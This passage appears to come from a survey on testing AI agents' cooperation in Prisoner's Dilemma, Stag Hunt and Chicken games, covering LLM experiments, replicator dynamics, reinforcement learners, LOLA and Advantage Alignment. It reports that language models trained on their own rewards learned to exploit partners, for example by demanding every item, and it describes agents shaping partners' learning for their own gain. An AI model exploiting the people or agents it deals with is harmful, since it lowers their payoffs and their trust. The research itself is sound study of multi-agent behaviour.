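The threshold of 1/3 is also the lowest continuation probability at which two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation. If the partner would otherwise cooperate, the two calculations are identical, since in both the player weighs an immediate gain against some chance of getting 1 instead of 3. But a defection in a repeated game causes the partner to retaliate, while in a single game between copies neither player's choice causes the other's.

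Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes, so it recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also counts what the choice is evidence for, so it recommends cooperating with a sufficiently similar player. Its defenders can argue that exact copies never make different moves, so neither can collect the extra point that defecting seems to offer. Causal theorists can answer that this only shows that copies who both reason well will get 1 point each, which is the usual dilemma.

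The objection does not apply to a company that writes one policy for all its agents. When two of them meet, the company's decision causes both moves, so it can compare the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection.

### Telling models how similar the other player is

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models follow either line of reasoning. They gave nine models a single Prisoner's Dilemma with T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0, for which the calculation above puts the threshold at 1/2. The prompt told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, that both agents were trying to maximise their own points, and that the other agent had the same information. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each level.

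| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From 0% to 100%, reaching full cooperation at a similarity of 60% to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a similarity of 80%, then fell to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% throughout |
| GPT-4o | Mixed throughout, rising slowly |

If the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

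The six models in the first row seem to have cooperated for selfish reasons. Another language model categorised the reasoning they wrote before each decision. Throughout, they aimed to maximise their own payoff and mostly showed no concern for the players' combined payoff. Superrational reasoning became more common as the stated similarity rose. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its decision, but the results with different payoffs support this reading. When the researchers gave each player 3 extra points if the other cooperated, the calculated threshold fell to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the similarity reached 10% to 30%.

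GPT-5.4 mini followed the dominance argument even at 100%. Claude did too, reasoning that if both players thought identically and defecting was dominant, both would defect. Claude thus accepted that the players would choose alike but did not compare the two possible outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Most models assumed that an opponent who didn't match them would play its usual strategy, but a few assumed it would make the opposite move to theirs. Under the second assumption, the expected payoff is 2s for cooperating and s + 3(1 − s) for defecting, which raises the threshold for cooperating from 1/2 to 3/4.

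Five of the models also played Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Stag Hunt they usually hunted stag even without a similarity score, so a high score could do little to increase this, but a low score made them hunt stag less. Claude hunted stag less often at any similarity below 80% than with no information, though never less than half the time. If 0% similarity meant only that the other player decided independently, the score should have made no difference. The models may have taken it to mean that the other player would choose differently, which would leave them hunting stag alone.

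In the study's version of Chicken, both drivers get 0 if they swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. Without a similarity score, the models typically swerved 90% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium. Almost any score made most of them swerve every time. This fits the similarity calculation, in which always going straight against a driver who would otherwise swerve gets 1 − 11s on average, less than the 0 from swerving once s is above 1/11. At a similarity of 0%, however, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. One rationale was that going straight was safe because a completely different driver wouldn't make the same move.

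#### Where the score comes from

A similarity score is useful only if it reflects how the other player will behave in the game. Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score came from coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma treated that score as noise, but when it was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

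The researchers then computed real scores from how often the models gave the same answers, and had the models play each other. Each player would get a payoff of 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

| Basis of the score | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Agreement on expert-level exam questions | 1.02 |
| Agreement on moral choices | 1.73 |
| Agreement on personality questions | 1.71 |
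| Exam questions, with each model judging the other's answers and reasoning | 1.62 |

The same models cooperated or defected depending on which questions the researchers chose and who did the scoring. Mentioning the other player's identity in the prompt, even in passing, may therefore change the result. Wording matters too. When the prompt said how different the agents were, as a percentage, instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude never cooperated.

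### Fixed strategies

When two models fail to cooperate, it can be hard to tell which is responsible. Pairing a model with a fixed strategy solves this problem because the tester knows exactly how the strategy will respond. The table gives long-run payoffs per round in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Fixed opponent | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns | What the model's play can show |
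|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 4 | Whether it exploits a player that never retaliates |
| Always defects | 0 | 1 | Whether it stops cooperating with a player that exploits it |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | Whether it gives up a quick gain to keep a partner |
| Tit-for-tat, but defects in round one | 3 | 1 | Whether it forgives |

The last opponent separates three kinds of player. A forgiving player keeps cooperating after the first defection and earns 3 a round from then on. A player that itself uses tit-for-tat takes turns defecting with the opponent and averages 2. A player that never forgives ends up earning 1 a round.

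Results against the first opponent are harder to interpret. A model that never defects against it may be unwilling to exploit it, or may never have found out that the opponent doesn't retaliate. Running a separate set of games in which the model is told the opponent's strategy removes the second explanation.

Singh and colleagues report that the language models in their tournament against 240 fixed strategies didn't defect first, retaliated when the other player defected and sometimes forgave. A high average score alone would not show any of this, because a model could raise its average by exploiting opponents that never retaliate. The tester also needs the model's cooperation rate against each type of opponent.

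### Populations

A tester may also want to know what happens when many agents interact and users switch to whichever kind does best. Biologists and economists often model this with the replicator rule. In its simplest form, a strategy's share in the next generation is its current share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff, so strategies that earn more than average spread.

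When half the players in a large population cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and everyone meets opponents at random, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 2.5. The population average is 2, so the cooperators' share falls to 0.5 × 1.5 / 2, or 37.5%. The table shows this step and others.

| Game | Cooperators now | Cooperator's average | Defector's average | Population average | Cooperators next |
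|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 37.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 37.5% | 1.125 | 2.125 | 1.75 | 24.1% |
| Stag Hunt | 60% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.32 | 62.1% |
| Stag Hunt | 40% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.72 | 37.2% |
| Chicken | 80% | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.72 | 76.5% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperators keeps falling towards zero. In Stag Hunt, cooperators take over if they start above 50% of the population and disappear if they start below it. In Chicken, the share of cooperators moves towards 50% from either side, because each move earns a higher payoff when it is rarer.

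Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change any equilibrium, but it slows the replicator rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators fall from 50% to 37.5% in one step, but only to 47.9% if every payoff is 10 points higher. The number of generations in a simulation therefore means little without the payoffs.

The rule also works for strategies in repeated games. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the choice between grim trigger and always defecting is a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 1/8, above which grim trigger earns more. If 20% of players use grim trigger, they average 6.2 points a game against 5.6 for defectors, and grim trigger's share rises to 21.7%.

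### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied populations without querying a model in every round. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0), and ChatGPT-4o turned these into programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds. This method lets people inspect an agent's behaviour before deploying it, but it tests how well a model plans a strategy, not how it reacts during play.

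Cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other almost all the time. With the plainest prompt, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earned the following averages per round.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| **Cooperative** | 1.55 | 3.00 |

A user choosing between these two attitudes is in a Stag Hunt, with R=3.00, T=2.09, P=1.81 and S=1.55. The cooperative attitude is the better choice if the other user is more than 22% likely to choose it too. When ChatGPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones cooperated more and earned more, but the cooperative attitude became the better choice whichever attitude the other user chose, which changed the game between users from a Stag Hunt to Harmony.

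To see which attitude would spread, Willis and colleagues put 12 players in a population and had each play all the others. They then copied one player, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. They repeated this until only one attitude was left. An attitude with no advantage should take over in a proportion of runs equal to its starting share of the population.

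ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies had almost no advantage when they began as eight of the 12 players, alongside two cooperative and two neutral ones. In this starting mix, an aggressive player totals 21.37 points per round across its 11 matches, and a cooperative player totals 21.38. Aggressive players took over in 66% of runs, close to their starting share of 67%.

Giving each move a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake usually made aggressive takeovers more likely. The researchers suggest that such mistakes hide aggression, because a victim can't be sure that a defection was deliberate.

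#### Four newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table shows the share of runs with the plainest prompt in which aggressive strategies took over. The first two rows are the original results.

| Model | Equal start | Eight of 12 aggressive | Eight of 12 aggressive, with mistakes |
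|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 22% | 52% |
| No advantage | 33% | 67% | 67% |

With an equal start and no mistakes, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. That count understates the result, because cooperative and neutral strategies behaved so similarly that it matters little which of them won. Aggressive strategies took over less than a third of the time in all 12 combinations.

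That resistance was weak when aggressive players began as a majority and players could make mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies took over in 12% of runs without mistakes and 60% of runs with them. Across all three prompt styles, aggressive strategies rose above their starting share in three combinations, all with Gemini models, and reached 77% in one.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The evidence for this is thin, since the two Google models differ greatly. The prompt also matters a lot. From an equal start, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 24% of runs when the prompt described a real-world situation, compared with 2% for the plainest prompt. Each newer model coded its own strategies, whereas ChatGPT-4o coded them for both original models, so differences between the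 studies may partly reflect differences in coding.

#### Groups instead of pairs

Cooperation did worse in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three group games, with instructions to favour either the group (collective) or the individual user (selfish). In the Public Goods game, which is like a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, each player can keep a point or contribute it. Contributions are doubled and divided equally, so a player who contributes a point gets back half of it in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The other two games were about preventing a disaster and sharing a resource that regrows.

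The researchers simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher scores. After 2,000 generations, the population had settled into patterns that differed greatly with group size. Welfare below is scaled from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
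|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In a two-player game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting against the player responsible. Here players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they couldn't single anyone out. Another advantage of small groups is that some groups of four consist entirely of collective users by chance, and their high scores encourage others to copy them.

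The version of this study that Willis and colleagues presented at a workshop in May 2026 shows that cooperation between pairs doesn't guarantee cooperation in large groups. It compares three recent models and no older ones, so it doesn't support Zúñiga Bolívar's description of the study as finding that newer models make collective outcomes worse.

### People

Tests with people can show whether an agent that cooperates will get cooperation in return. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played social dilemmas with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agents to cooperate but cooperated less with them than with people. They seem to have acted out of greed rather than mistrust, which had been the usual explanation for defecting against a machine.

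In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) studied this in a laboratory with single and repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The artificial player acted on behalf of a person, as many deployed agents do. Because a defection in this game doesn't show what the player expected, the researchers also considered participants' beliefs. Like the earlier researchers, they describe people's treatment of the artificial player as exploitation.

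This behaviour varies by country. In a 2025 study that Deroy co-wrote, participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, but participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. A tester who recruits in only one country could therefore mistake a local habit for a general one.

The agent's own behaviour also affects how much people cooperate with it. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played with language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as people drew from each other, even though those agents sometimes broke promises made before the game. The cooperative agents' lower result suggests that being reliably kind is not enough to draw that much cooperation.

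The prospect of meeting again may increase cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played Prisoner's Dilemmas of uncertain length with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2, and cooperation with the chatbot was high. Participants could talk to it before every round or only before the first, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a partner they couldn't talk to.

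## Testing agents that learn as they play

The language models in the experiments above adapt to a partner only by reading the record of earlier rounds in their prompts. Their parameters stay fixed, so they start each new game the same way if the record is empty. Reinforcement learning makes more lasting changes to an agent, adjusting it after each round or batch of games to do more of whatever earned high payoffs. Two such agents can begin by cooperating and end by defecting even if the game stays the same. A tester therefore has to report where the agents started, how fast they learned and when the test stopped.

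### Two independent learners

The simplest kind of learner is *independent*: it tracks which of its moves has earned more and treats the other player as part of its surroundings. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Averaging over the four cells of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma gives the agent an expected payoff of

1 + 3q − p

The partner's cooperation is worth 3 to the agent, and its own cooperation costs it 1, whatever q is.

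Suppose both agents start by cooperating with probability 0.5, so each expects 2 points. Defecting has earned each of them 1 point more on average than cooperating, so each lowers its probability of cooperating, say to 0.4. If only one agent had done this, its payoff would have risen to 2.1, but because both did, each now gets 1.8. Defecting still earns 1 point more, so both keep reducing their cooperation until neither cooperates and each gets 1. Neither learner accounts for its partner's changes, which lower its payoff by three times as much as its own changes raise it.

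The same calculation for the other two games shows how an agent's payoff changes as it cooperates more.

| Standard table | Expected payoff | Change in payoff as p rises | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 + 3q − p | −1 | always cooperates less |
| Stag Hunt | 1 + 2q − p + 2pq | 2q − 1 | cooperates more if q is above 1/2 |
| Chicken | 4q + p − 2pq | 1 − 2q | cooperates more if q is below 1/2 |

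In Stag Hunt, the learners' starting probabilities of hunting stag determine the result. Two learners that both start at 0.6 always end up hunting stag, and two that start at 0.4 end up hunting hare. If they start at different probabilities but learn at the same speed in small steps, they end up hunting stag when their starting probabilities add up to more than 1. This is true of half of all pairs when starting points are drawn at random. Raising P from 1 to 2 makes hare the risk-dominant choice and increases the required total to 4/3, so only 22% of pairs end up hunting stag.

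In Chicken, a small difference between the agents grows. An agent whose partner swerves more than half the time learns to go straight, and its partner then learns to swerve more. The agent that starts out slightly less likely to swerve ends up never swerving and earns 4 a round, while the other earns 1. In the large population in the previous section, by contrast, the replicator rule brought the share of cooperators to one half.

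A tester who runs a learning experiment only once can draw the wrong conclusion from Stag Hunt or Chicken, because the result may reflect only the random starting values. This risk is lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where these learners reach the same outcome from any start.

### Learners that remember the last round

The agents above can't retaliate, because they have no memory. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave learners a record of past rounds. Their agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward for each move in each situation and corrects the estimate after every round. They all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. Learning was harder against a second Q-learner, because each agent kept changing the problem the other was trying to solve. Agents did best when they had longer histories,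 stored their estimates in simple tables instead of neural networks, and spent longer trying out moves. Success against a fixed strategy is therefore weak evidence that a learner will do well against another learner.

Agents that remember past moves can learn to cooperate, but selfish learners rarely do. In the standard payoff table, cooperating lowers an agent's score by 1 point in the current round, while a partner's cooperation raises it by 3. Over a long game, an agent therefore benefits from cooperating only if doing so raises the probability that its partner cooperates in the next round by about 33 percentage points or more. A partner with a random strategy is as likely to reward defection as cooperation, so defecting usually scores higher at the start. Once both agents always defect, neither gains anything from a single cooperative move.

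McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, measured how often such learners reach mutual cooperation. Their agents played a long repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T=2, R=1, P=0 and S=−1. Each agent's strategy gave its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, and the agent kept a small random change to that strategy only if the change raised its own payoff. From 100,000 random starting pairs, about 6% reached mutual cooperation and the vast majority reached mutual defection. Pairs that began by always defecting continued to do so.

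Some selfish learners do cooperate. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) looked for the conditions under which two Q-learners that remember one round cooperate. These include giving future rewards a lot of weight, rarely trying random moves and learning in small steps. Barfuss and Meylahn also attribute cooperation partly to the randomness of learning itself, which can move a pair out of mutual defection.

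A learner can also choose among complete strategies, such as grim trigger, instead of single moves. *Learning with repeated-game strategies* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) reports simulations of such learners. Grim trigger was the most common strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger were the most common in Stag Hunt and Chicken. Pairs that settled quickly ended up cooperating, but pairs that took extremely long did not. Many people also learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and models of human learning failed to predict this until researchers let the simulated players learn whole strategies.

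### Learners that are easily satisfied

Michael Macy and Andreas Flache reached a more hopeful result in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). Their agents compare each move's payoff with an aspiration level, a payoff they regard as good enough, rather than with the other move's payoff. An agent becomes more likely to repeat a move that earns more than this level and less likely to repeat one that earns less. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) rebuilt this model in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* and analysed the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration of 2.

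The size of each adjustment depends on how far the payoff is from the aspiration, as a fraction of the largest possible gap (here 2), and on a learning rate between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5 and both agents cooperating half the time, one round has these effects:

| Outcome | Payoffs | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3, both satisfied | 62.5% each |
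| Both defect | 1 and 1, both disappointed | 62.5% each |
| One defects | 4 and 0, one satisfied, one disappointed | 25% each |

Mutual defection pushes these agents towards cooperation, because it disappoints both. The pushes towards and away from cooperation cancel out on average when each agent cooperates 37% of the time, and a pair can stay near that point for a long while. But a lucky run of mutual cooperation can raise both agents' probability of cooperating so close to 1 that they never defect again. With a learning rate of 0.5, almost every pair had reached this state after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, the pairs were still cooperating around 37% of the time after 2,097,152 rounds, even though in theory they are guaranteed to reach full cooperation eventually. A test of these slower learners that stopped after a million rounds could easily have led to the wrong conclusion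 that they never learn to cooperate.

Macy and Flache's result is also fragile. If each agent picks the wrong move once in a thousand rounds, runs of cooperation occasionally break, and slow learners take a long time to rebuild them. Lowering the aspiration to 0.5 harms cooperation more, because mutual defection then satisfies both agents too. Izquierdo and colleagues started pairs of these agents at a 90% probability of cooperating. Without mistakes, about 70% of pairs settled on cooperation and 30% on defection. With rare mistakes, the simulations suggest that only mutual defection lasts in the long run. One accidental defection disrupts mutual cooperation, whereas an accidental cooperation between defectors rewards the partner for defecting and punishes the agent that slipped.

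In the standard Stag Hunt with the same low aspiration, the point where both agents cooperate half the time is unstable, as it was for the independent learners. With an aspiration between 1 and 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players in any of the three games, so without mistakes agents should end up there in all three. The outcome therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the payoff table, and the claim that "learning agents defect" is incomplete without the rule.

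### When cooperation takes time

Leibo and colleagues object to treating cooperation as a single act. They apply the word "cooperative" to a policy, the rule that turns what an agent observes into actions. They add that agents decide at slightly different times, so one can react to what the other is starting to do. They call a game with these features a sequential social dilemma if the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies meet the same inequalities as the payoffs in a two-move social dilemma.

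They built two such games on a grid, and each play lasted 1,000 steps. Each agent saw only the part of the grid around and in front of it. The agents learned with a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table.

In *Gathering*, two agents collect apples that are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes the other for a while after two hits. Hitting the other agent earns nothing directly, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. In *Wolfpack*, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close.

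After 40 million training steps, agents in Gathering fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in firing rates were almost always increases. In Wolfpack, agents hunted together more when the reward for joint captures was larger and when the capture distance was wider.

Leibo and colleagues then converted the results into payoff tables:

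1. They collected policies from the settings that produced little aggression and called these cooperative. Policies from the settings that produced much aggression became the defecting ones. For Wolfpack, the cooperative policies came from settings with a large reward for joint captures and a wide capture distance, and the defecting ones from settings where both were small.
2. They drew policies from the two collections and had them play the game against each other.
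3. They averaged the rewards of two cooperators, two defectors and mixed pairs, which gave R, P, T and S.
4. They repeated this for many settings of the game and checked which social dilemma, if any, each table matched.

In Gathering, most settings that produced a social dilemma produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent gains by removing a peaceful rival (greed), and it does better by firing back than by putting up with attacks (fear). Firing back helps because two aggressive agents keep removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack produced all three games, depending on the settings.

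When Leibo and colleagues enlarged the agents' neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Larger networks seem to help agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, so the extra capacity helped aggression. In Wolfpack, two wolves have to find or wait for each other, so it helped cooperation. An analyst who saw only a Prisoner's Dilemma table from each game would miss this difference and expect the same remedies to work in both.

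Other changes had the same effect in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, whereas in the grim trigger calculation patience favors cooperation. In Gathering, the reward for removing a rival comes later, so it is worth more to a patient agent. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less.

The explanation about skill also reveals a weakness in the labels. An agent raised among plentiful apples may simply never have learned to aim, so labelling its policy cooperative doesn't show what it would do after more practice in a poor environment. The payoff tables describe the policies that Leibo and colleagues happened to collect, and other policies could produce a different game. Researchers still use the approach. *CoopEval* (2026) cites SocialJax, a suite of sequential social dilemmas for testing learning agents that also appeared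 in 2026.

### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

All these learners treat a changing partner as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) corrects this with LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its own policy affects what its partner will learn next.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected long-run payoffs. An independent ("naive") learner moves θ₁ a small step δ in the direction that raises V₁:

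θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as θ₁ changes. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a naive step of size η, and maximises its payoff after that step. This adds a term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product pushes agent 1 towards policies that teach agent 2 to behave in ways that benefit agent 1. (The raised T only arranges the numbers so that they can be multiplied.)

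In a single round of each standard game, θ is the probability of cooperating. The extra term follows from the payoffs given earlier, with η set to 0.1.

| Standard table | Starting point | Naive push on p | LOLA's extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | p = q = 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | p = q = 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.56 |
| Chicken | p = q = 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 |

In Stag Hunt, LOLA's extra push leads two learners to hunt stag when they would otherwise have drifted to hare. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA changes nothing, because the partner does best to learn defection whatever the agent does. LOLA can help in this game only if the agents meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's moves. An agent that answers defection with defection then teaches its partner that defecting lowers its payoff.

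Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, McAvoy's game with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Each policy had five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In 50 training runs, two naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 a round, almost pure mutual defection. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to steady cooperation, and their play matched tit-for-tat about 81% of the time.

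Mixed pairs show whether an agent has a reason to adopt LOLA. The rows give the payoff of an agent using each rule.

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA whichever of the two learning rules its partner uses, so choosing between the rules is a game of Harmony. A more elaborate agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA did no better against a LOLA agent than plain LOLA.

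Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, in which two agents walk around a grid picking up red and blue coins. Each coin is worth 1 point to whichever agent takes it, but the agent whose colour it is loses 2 points if the other takes it. Naive learners picked up every coin they could. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. These agents needed access to their partner's parameters, which they would not have if another company had built the partner. When they had to estimate the parameters from the partner's behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

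In Chicken, LOLA's added term makes each driver go straight more often in order to teach the other to swerve. Two identical drivers using the rule with η = 0.1 would both settle at swerving one time in eight, crash in 77% of games and average about 0.6 points, compared with 2 in the mixed equilibrium. Any small difference between them would eventually make one of them yield. *COLA* (2022) calls such behaviour "arrogant". Each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner it can shape, and makes no allowance for being shaped in turn, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong about the other. The added term can also push agents away from a stable point where neither had reason to change.

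Later researchers mostly tried to fix these faults. *COLA* (consistent LOLA) focuses on the mismatch between how an agent assumes its partner learns and how the partner really learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) calculates the effect of the partner's step directly instead of approximating it. In its experiments, this was more consistent and easier to program. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still lists the trouble with stable points among LOLA's limitations. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for a language model with billions of them.

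### Reaching the stag

An agent in a Stag Hunt can learn to hunt stag without modelling its partner's learning if it maximises the total payoff of both players. In the standard table that total is 2 + p + q + 4pq, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of hunting stag, so hunting stag more often always raises it. Suppose both agents start by hunting stag 20% of the time and only one of them maximises the total. That agent hunts stag more and more often. Once it does so more than half the time, a selfish partner also gains by hunting stag, and the pair reaches 4 points each.

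The same rule fails in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent that maximises the total always cooperates and its selfish partner always defects. McAvoy and colleagues therefore designed a learner that usually tries to raise the total when the two payoffs are close, and to reduce the difference when one player is getting ahead. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most pairs with one such learner came to cooperate, even when the other player was selfish. If players could also switch learning rules, selfish learning died out in many games, but only when rules changed more slowly than strategies. When both changed at a similar speed, selfish learning was favoured.

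Golman and Page compared individual learning, in which players respond to what they expect from others, with cultural learning, in which they copy whoever is doing well. Cultural learning reached the better equilibrium of their Stag Hunts from more starting points. With only two moves, the two rules would have the same tipping point, because both favour stag once it pays more than hare. The advantage of copying therefore depends on having several kinds of stag and hare to choose from, and a test with the standard two-move table wouldn't show it.

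### Training language models by reward

Language models don't start with random policies, and the models in the earlier sections often cooperated without any training in these games. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this cooperation survives reinforcement learning. They trained only a small set of parameters added to open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself and received its own points as reward.

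The first game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the moves were called A and B and the prompt never named the game. In the second, two agents divided hats, books and balls, which they valued differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each agent held a secret rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand valued each coin at 10, and the other valued it at 1. The agents exchanged one message each and then said how many coins they wanted. If they asked for more coins than there were, each received a share in proportion to its request.

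Every model ended up playing selfishly in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and fell to it. In the second game, the agents learned to demand everything, even items of little value to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins. Piche and colleagues conclude that developers can unintentionally produce this behaviour just by training each agent on its own objective.

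They tried two alternatives. One rewarded each agent with the sum of both agents' points. The other was Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that avoids its heavy computation. An *advantage* is how much better a move turned out than the agent's usual result. Ordinary training strengthens moves with a high advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the partner's advantage by the agent's own recent advantages. The result resembles tit-for-tat, because training strengthens moves that help the partner when things have gone well for the agent lately, and moves that hurt the partner when they have gone badly.

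The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of rewards | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
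| Advantage Alignment | Sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

These figures can serve as payoff tables for developers choosing a training method. A developer choosing between selfish training and the sum of rewards is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R=49.9, T=50.6, P=27.5 and S=17.5, where greed (T−R) is only 0.7 and fear (P−S) is 10.0. A developer choosing between selfish training and Advantage Alignment is in a Stag Hunt with R=41.6, T=30.0, P=27.5 and S=26.2. Advantage Alignment is the better choice if there is more than about a 10% chance that the other developer uses it too. The 41.6 is an average over eight training runs that varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 8.5.

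Advantage Alignment also worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents averaged 2.96 points a round, compared with 1.0 without the added term. Two of the eight runs still ended in selfish play. Training partly against stored older versions of the agent mattered most in the division game. Without them, the average reward fell from about 111 to 83, which is what agents that demand everything earn. Telling an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not reliably produce cooperation in the other two games.

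#### Training an exploiter

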